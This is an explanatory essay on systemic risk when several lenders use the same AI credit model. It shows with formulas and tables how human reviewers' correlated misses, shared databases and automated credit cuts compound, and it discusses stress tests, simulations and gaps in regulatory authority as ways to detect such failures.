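Systemic risk is harm that arises from many systems, users or institutions together and is not visible in any one of them. A hospital can miss such harm even after combining the results of all its own clinicians, because some harms appear only when someone combines the results of many organisations. An oversight test can also easily miss it, because the test covers one group of overseers working with one AI system, and every group can pass its own test while the arrangement as a whole fails.

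Lending is a useful example because applicants refused by one lender usually try another. Suppose five lenders buy the same AI model to assess loan applications from self-employed people. The model recommends approval or refusal with a reason, and a loan officer reviews the recommendation. Each lender has tested its officers with planted failures, and they caught 90% of the wrong refusals.

However, when a builder's customers pay in three large instalments a year, the model mistakes the months between payments for a loss of income. It recommends refusal because "income fell 70% since March". The figure is correct, so an officer can find the mistake only by reading a full year of bank statements. The officer at Lender A doesn't read them. The builder then applies to Lender B, where the same model gives another officer the same misleading reason.

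### What each person can see and stop

| Person | Can see | Cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | One application, with the model's recommendation and reason | That another lender refused the same person for the same reason | One wrong refusal |
| Lender's risk manager | All decisions and overrides at that lender | What happened to applicants who went elsewhere | The model at that lender |
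| Model's supplier | The model's design and any complaints from lenders | Final decisions, unless the lenders report them | The model at all five lenders, if the contracts allow it |
| Financial regulator | What the lenders report | Which lenders share a model, unless it asks them | The lenders' use of the model, but the supplier only if the law provides for it |

Together these people have enough information to find the flaw, but none of them has the job of combining it. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may be spread over several organisations, but say that someone must then explicitly allocate the tasks.

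Errors can also spread from one lender to another. Suppose Lender A records its mistaken refusal in a shared credit database, and Lender B's model treats an earlier refusal as a sign of risk. Lender B's officer sees a low score and a previous refusal, which look like two pieces of evidence but come from the same mistake. Even if the officer overrides the score, the false warning stays in the database, where Lender C can see it.

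Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a similar problem inside a single AI system, which may store false information in memory and later treat it as fact. They argue that the most serious failures also weaken people's ability to notice and correct errors. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

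### Why a second reviewer adds less than their score suggests

Among people whom the model wrongly refuses at both lenders, only those whose mistake both officers miss end up with no loan from either. If each officer misses 10% of wrong refusals and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. But the officers read the same reason on the same screen, so a case that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, m, the chance that both miss is

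m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses on the same cases. If each reviewer misses 10% of wrong refusals and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both miss the same case is 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.09) = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 people whom the model wrongly refuses at both lenders, 55 are left without a loan, compared with 10 if the reviewers' misses were independent.

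Lender A's officer misses 100 of those 1,000 people, and Lender B's officer then misses 55 of the 100. Lender B's officer catches 90% of wrong refusals in a test, but only 45% of those that Lender A's officer has already missed.

Adding reviewers helps less than their individual scores suggest, but the correlation between pairs of reviewers is not enough to calculate how much less. The next table shows two possibilities, both with a correlation of 0.5 between any two reviewers. In the first, all the reviewers reach the same verdict in half the cases, perhaps because they rely on the same line on the screen, and judge independently in the rest. In the second, reviewers judge separately, but some cases are much harder than others (their difficulty follows a beta distribution).

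| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if they share a verdict in half the cases | All miss, if cases differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 3.85% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 5.0% | 1.3% |

Either way, ten correlated reviewers miss more than two independent ones.

To measure the correlation between their officers' misses, lenders have to give the officers the same planted failures. Two officers who each miss 20 out of 200 will share about two misses if their misses are independent and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. Five lenders that each write their own test cases cannot make this comparison, however carefully they test.

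Reducing the correlation between officers' misses can help as much as making each officer more accurate. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 would cut the share of cases both miss from 5.5% to 2.8%. Halving each officer's miss rate while the correlation stayed at 0.5 would cut that share to 2.6%. To reduce the correlation, a lender could try showing officers the year's bank statements before the model's reason. Some correlation would probably remain because some cases are hard for everyone, like the hardest defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

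### Whether different models make different mistakes

The lenders could also buy from different suppliers, but this may give them less variety than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

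Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A lender therefore can't tell from the suppliers' names whether two models will fail differently. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness of the measure. The measure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

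*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula for two reviewers, because they describe the size and direction of forecasting errors rather than misses. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human figures come from earlier research and an unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

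Many financial organisations rely on the same few companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of surveyed firms and 48% of surveyed regulators used OpenAI's models, and that the three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms. These figures cover any use of the models, not just credit decisions, and many firms use more than one company's models. But a regulator that uses AI to look for flaws in lenders' decisions could be using the same model as the lenders.

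*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems built on the same general-purpose model give the same people bad results. The findings were mixed and depended significantly on how developers adapted the model. Lenders that share a model should therefore measure how many failures they have in common instead of assuming that they share them all.

#### When a more accurate model leaves more people without a loan

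Suppose two lenders use different models without human review. Each model wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who could repay, and the errors are independent, so 1% of these applicants are refused by both lenders. A supplier then offers a model that wrongly refuses only 8%. The new model does better in each lender's own test, but if both lenders adopt it and it gives both the same answers, the share refused by both rises to 8%. The old models would do worse on this measure only if the correlation between their errors were above about 0.78.

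Each lender would still turn away fewer good customers with the new model, so someone has to decide which matters more. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that a group's decisions can become worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. This can happen in normal use, without an unexpected crisis.

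### Simulations of many decision-makers

A simulation can model what happens after individual decisions. The designers specify who takes part, what each participant wants and knows, and how they affect one another. They then run the simulated market many times, changing one feature, such as how many lenders share a model. They might measure how many people get no loan or how far total lending falls.

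Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using real CVs and job descriptions that 20 language models had scored. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, the figure was about 20%. If every firm used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so the figures do not measure unfair exclusion directly.

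The researchers then added limits on hiring, with 60 applicants competing for jobs at 30 firms that had one place each. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found a job got, on average, one they ranked higher. The strongest applicants received several offers, chose one, and left the other places open. However, the firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model, because they were less likely to hire the best-qualified people.

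The arrangement that looked worst for applicants in the interview simulation therefore looked best for those who found a job once the simulation included a fixed number of places. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also casts doubt on the claim that a shared algorithm raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere. The result may apply less well to loans, because lenders do not have to approve a fixed number. If a shared model wrongly refuses builders, the lenders may lend the money to others or not lend it at all.

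Systems that act without waiting for approval can also react to one another. Suppose the five lenders let their model reduce businesses' credit limits automatically. When sales fall in one town, the model cuts limits at all five lenders on the same day. Some businesses then miss payments, which leads the model to make further cuts. An officer who reviews any one of these cuts may find it justified, because the business has missed a payment.

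Financial authorities have begun to study similar effects in trading. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that in April 2026 the Bank was working with foreign partners to examine whether AI agents might sell together during a crisis and make it worse. The report gives no results. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

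Requiring a person to approve every action probably would not work. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called this unrealistic in June, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The lenders could instead require approval when their combined cuts in one day pass a limit, but they would first have to give someone the combined figures.

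### A stress test that compared firms' plans

Financial stress tests usually ask whether each bank could survive a severe shock. A bank may have a sound plan to sell its bonds, but the plan fails if everyone else sells the same bonds that day. The Bank of England (2024) therefore ran an exercise with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, to see how their plans affected one another. Its method would also suit lenders that share an AI model, though the exercise did not concern AI.

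The firms started from their actual finances on 31 October 2023. The Bank gave them a scenario of a sudden geopolitical crisis, with daily paths for about 40 market measures over ten business days. In the scenario, interest rates on UK government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points and a hedge fund collapsed. Each firm worked out how the shock would affect it and how it would respond.

The Bank then compared the answers and found that the firms' expectations could not all be met. Many non-bank firms planned to obtain extra repo, which is short-term borrowing secured on bonds. The banks could lend more but generally did not intend to at the start of the crisis. In a second round, the Bank told firms about such mismatches, made the scenario more severe based on their first answers, and asked whether they would change their plans.

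In the results, firms other than banks faced demands for about £94 billion in cash or securities to cover their positions. The market for UK government bonds largely kept working, but the market for company bonds suddenly stopped working because firms wanted to sell much faster than others were willing to buy. The firms' combined reactions made the original shock worse, which nobody could have learned from any single firm's plan.

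The five lenders could use the same procedure. Suppose the supplier announces that its model has been misreading incomes for a month. Each lender writes down what it would do, and three of them plan to stop lending to self-employed people for two weeks because customers can go elsewhere. Each plan is reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that the other two lenders would have to handle all the applications from self-employed people. If those two can review a combined 200 a day by hand and 600 arrive, 400 people a day will have to wait.

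The Bank also plans to include advanced AI in its 2027 stress test of how financial firms keep their services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cybersecurity abilities of such AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Since the 2027 scenario concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services, it probably won't show whether loan officers at different firms overlook the same problems.

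### Crisis exercises and missing authority

A crisis exercise tests whether people can coordinate when they have incomplete information and little time. Organisers write a scenario and release it in pieces at planned moments, often to different participants. Participants respond using their normal contacts and legal powers. Observers record who learned what, who made each decision, and which decisions nobody could make.

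In October 2026, a UK financial industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider. Another exercise, scheduled for December, was to examine how financial authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving advanced AI happened at once. Business Quarter describes the subjects of these exercises but gives no findings, so they do not yet show how well the authorities would cope.

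An exercise for the five lenders could begin when an officer at Lender A discovers the problem with builders' incomes. The organisers give the supplier two similar complaints and the regulator a news report about a builder whom four lenders have refused. Observers measure how long it takes for someone to list all the affected lenders, stop the model at each one, and arrange new decisions for people it wrongly refused. They also check whether anyone corrects the shared credit database.

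The exercise might show that Lender A can switch off only its own model, that the supplier must by contract give 30 days' notice before withdrawing the product, and that the regulator has power over the lenders but not the supplier. The loan officer's test would have counted as a success, because the officer noticed the error and corrected the application.

Britain's Critical Third Parties Regime is a scheme for regulating companies that supply essential services to the financial system. In April 2026, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that its powers were "sitting unused", according to CNA. A minister expected the first decisions on which suppliers to include by the end of the year. A crisis exercise should not assume that regulators can use these powers over a supplier the government has not yet named.

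Knowledge and authority can also be in different organisations. For example, Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Hugging Face contained the July intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

### How much depends on assumed behaviour

The most serious objection to all these methods is that their results can depend heavily on assumptions about how people and systems will behave. Suppose the lenders' shared model first cuts credit by £100 million. If every £100 of cuts causes enough missed payments to trigger another £50, the total cut will eventually be £200 million. If it triggers another £80, the total will be £500 million. Nobody knows the figure in advance, because it depends on whether businesses can find money elsewhere and whether officers intervene.

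The Bank of England's exercise avoided some guesswork by asking real firms what they would do, but people may act differently in a real crisis. The results also depended on the starting date, October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more than they borrowed in the government-bond repo market. By the time the Bank published the results in November 2024, the funds had become large net borrowers. The Bank regards the exercise as more useful for understanding behaviour than for predicting exact losses.

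A gap in authority or communication depends less on such assumptions. If no one can tell all five lenders to stop using a faulty model, that remains true whether the first £100 of cuts leads to another £50 or £80. The mismatch over repo is similarly informative, although it depends on what the firms said they would do.

This defence works better for failures than for successes. An exercise reveals a real problem if the participants cannot find the supplier's emergency contact, but if they reach the supplier within five minutes, it may be because everyone knew about the exercise and stayed near the telephone. Even an apparent gap needs checking against the law and the contracts, because the organisers may have failed to invite the official who had the necessary power.

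### What larger simulations could reveal and what depends on later choices

The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* distinguishes between testing an existing model, which people can use directly, and forecasting a future model, whose abilities they have to infer. A similar distinction is useful for systemic risk. Testers can study connections that already exist, but some dangers depend on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made:

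| Risk | What a larger test could reveal now | Later choice that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several lenders wrongly refuse the same people | How often officers miss the same planted failures | More lenders buy the same model, or suppliers merge |
| Automatic credit cuts reinforce one another | How large the cuts become under different assumptions | Lenders remove the need for human approval |
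| Nobody can withdraw a faulty model everywhere | Missing contacts, powers and contract terms | The government gives a regulator authority over the supplier |
| Lenders cannot cope without the model | How many applications they can handle by hand | Lenders cut staff, or the remaining staff lose the skill |

For the later choices, a simulation can show the effects of each option but not how likely anyone is to choose it. For instance, it could estimate what would happen if a third lender let the model cut credit limits, but the lender's decision may depend on competition, public opinion or a change of government.

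These conditions can change within months. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the risk could grow quickly. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described growing connections through common technologies and providers, and recent incidents that showed how hard it was to control agents, both individually and in groups.

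As with updates to a single system, the lenders and their regulator should therefore agree in advance which changes will require a new exercise, such as another lender adopting the model or any lender allowing it to act without approval. Someone also has to collect reports of these changes from all five lenders, because changes at the other four may increase a lender's risk even if it changes nothing itself.
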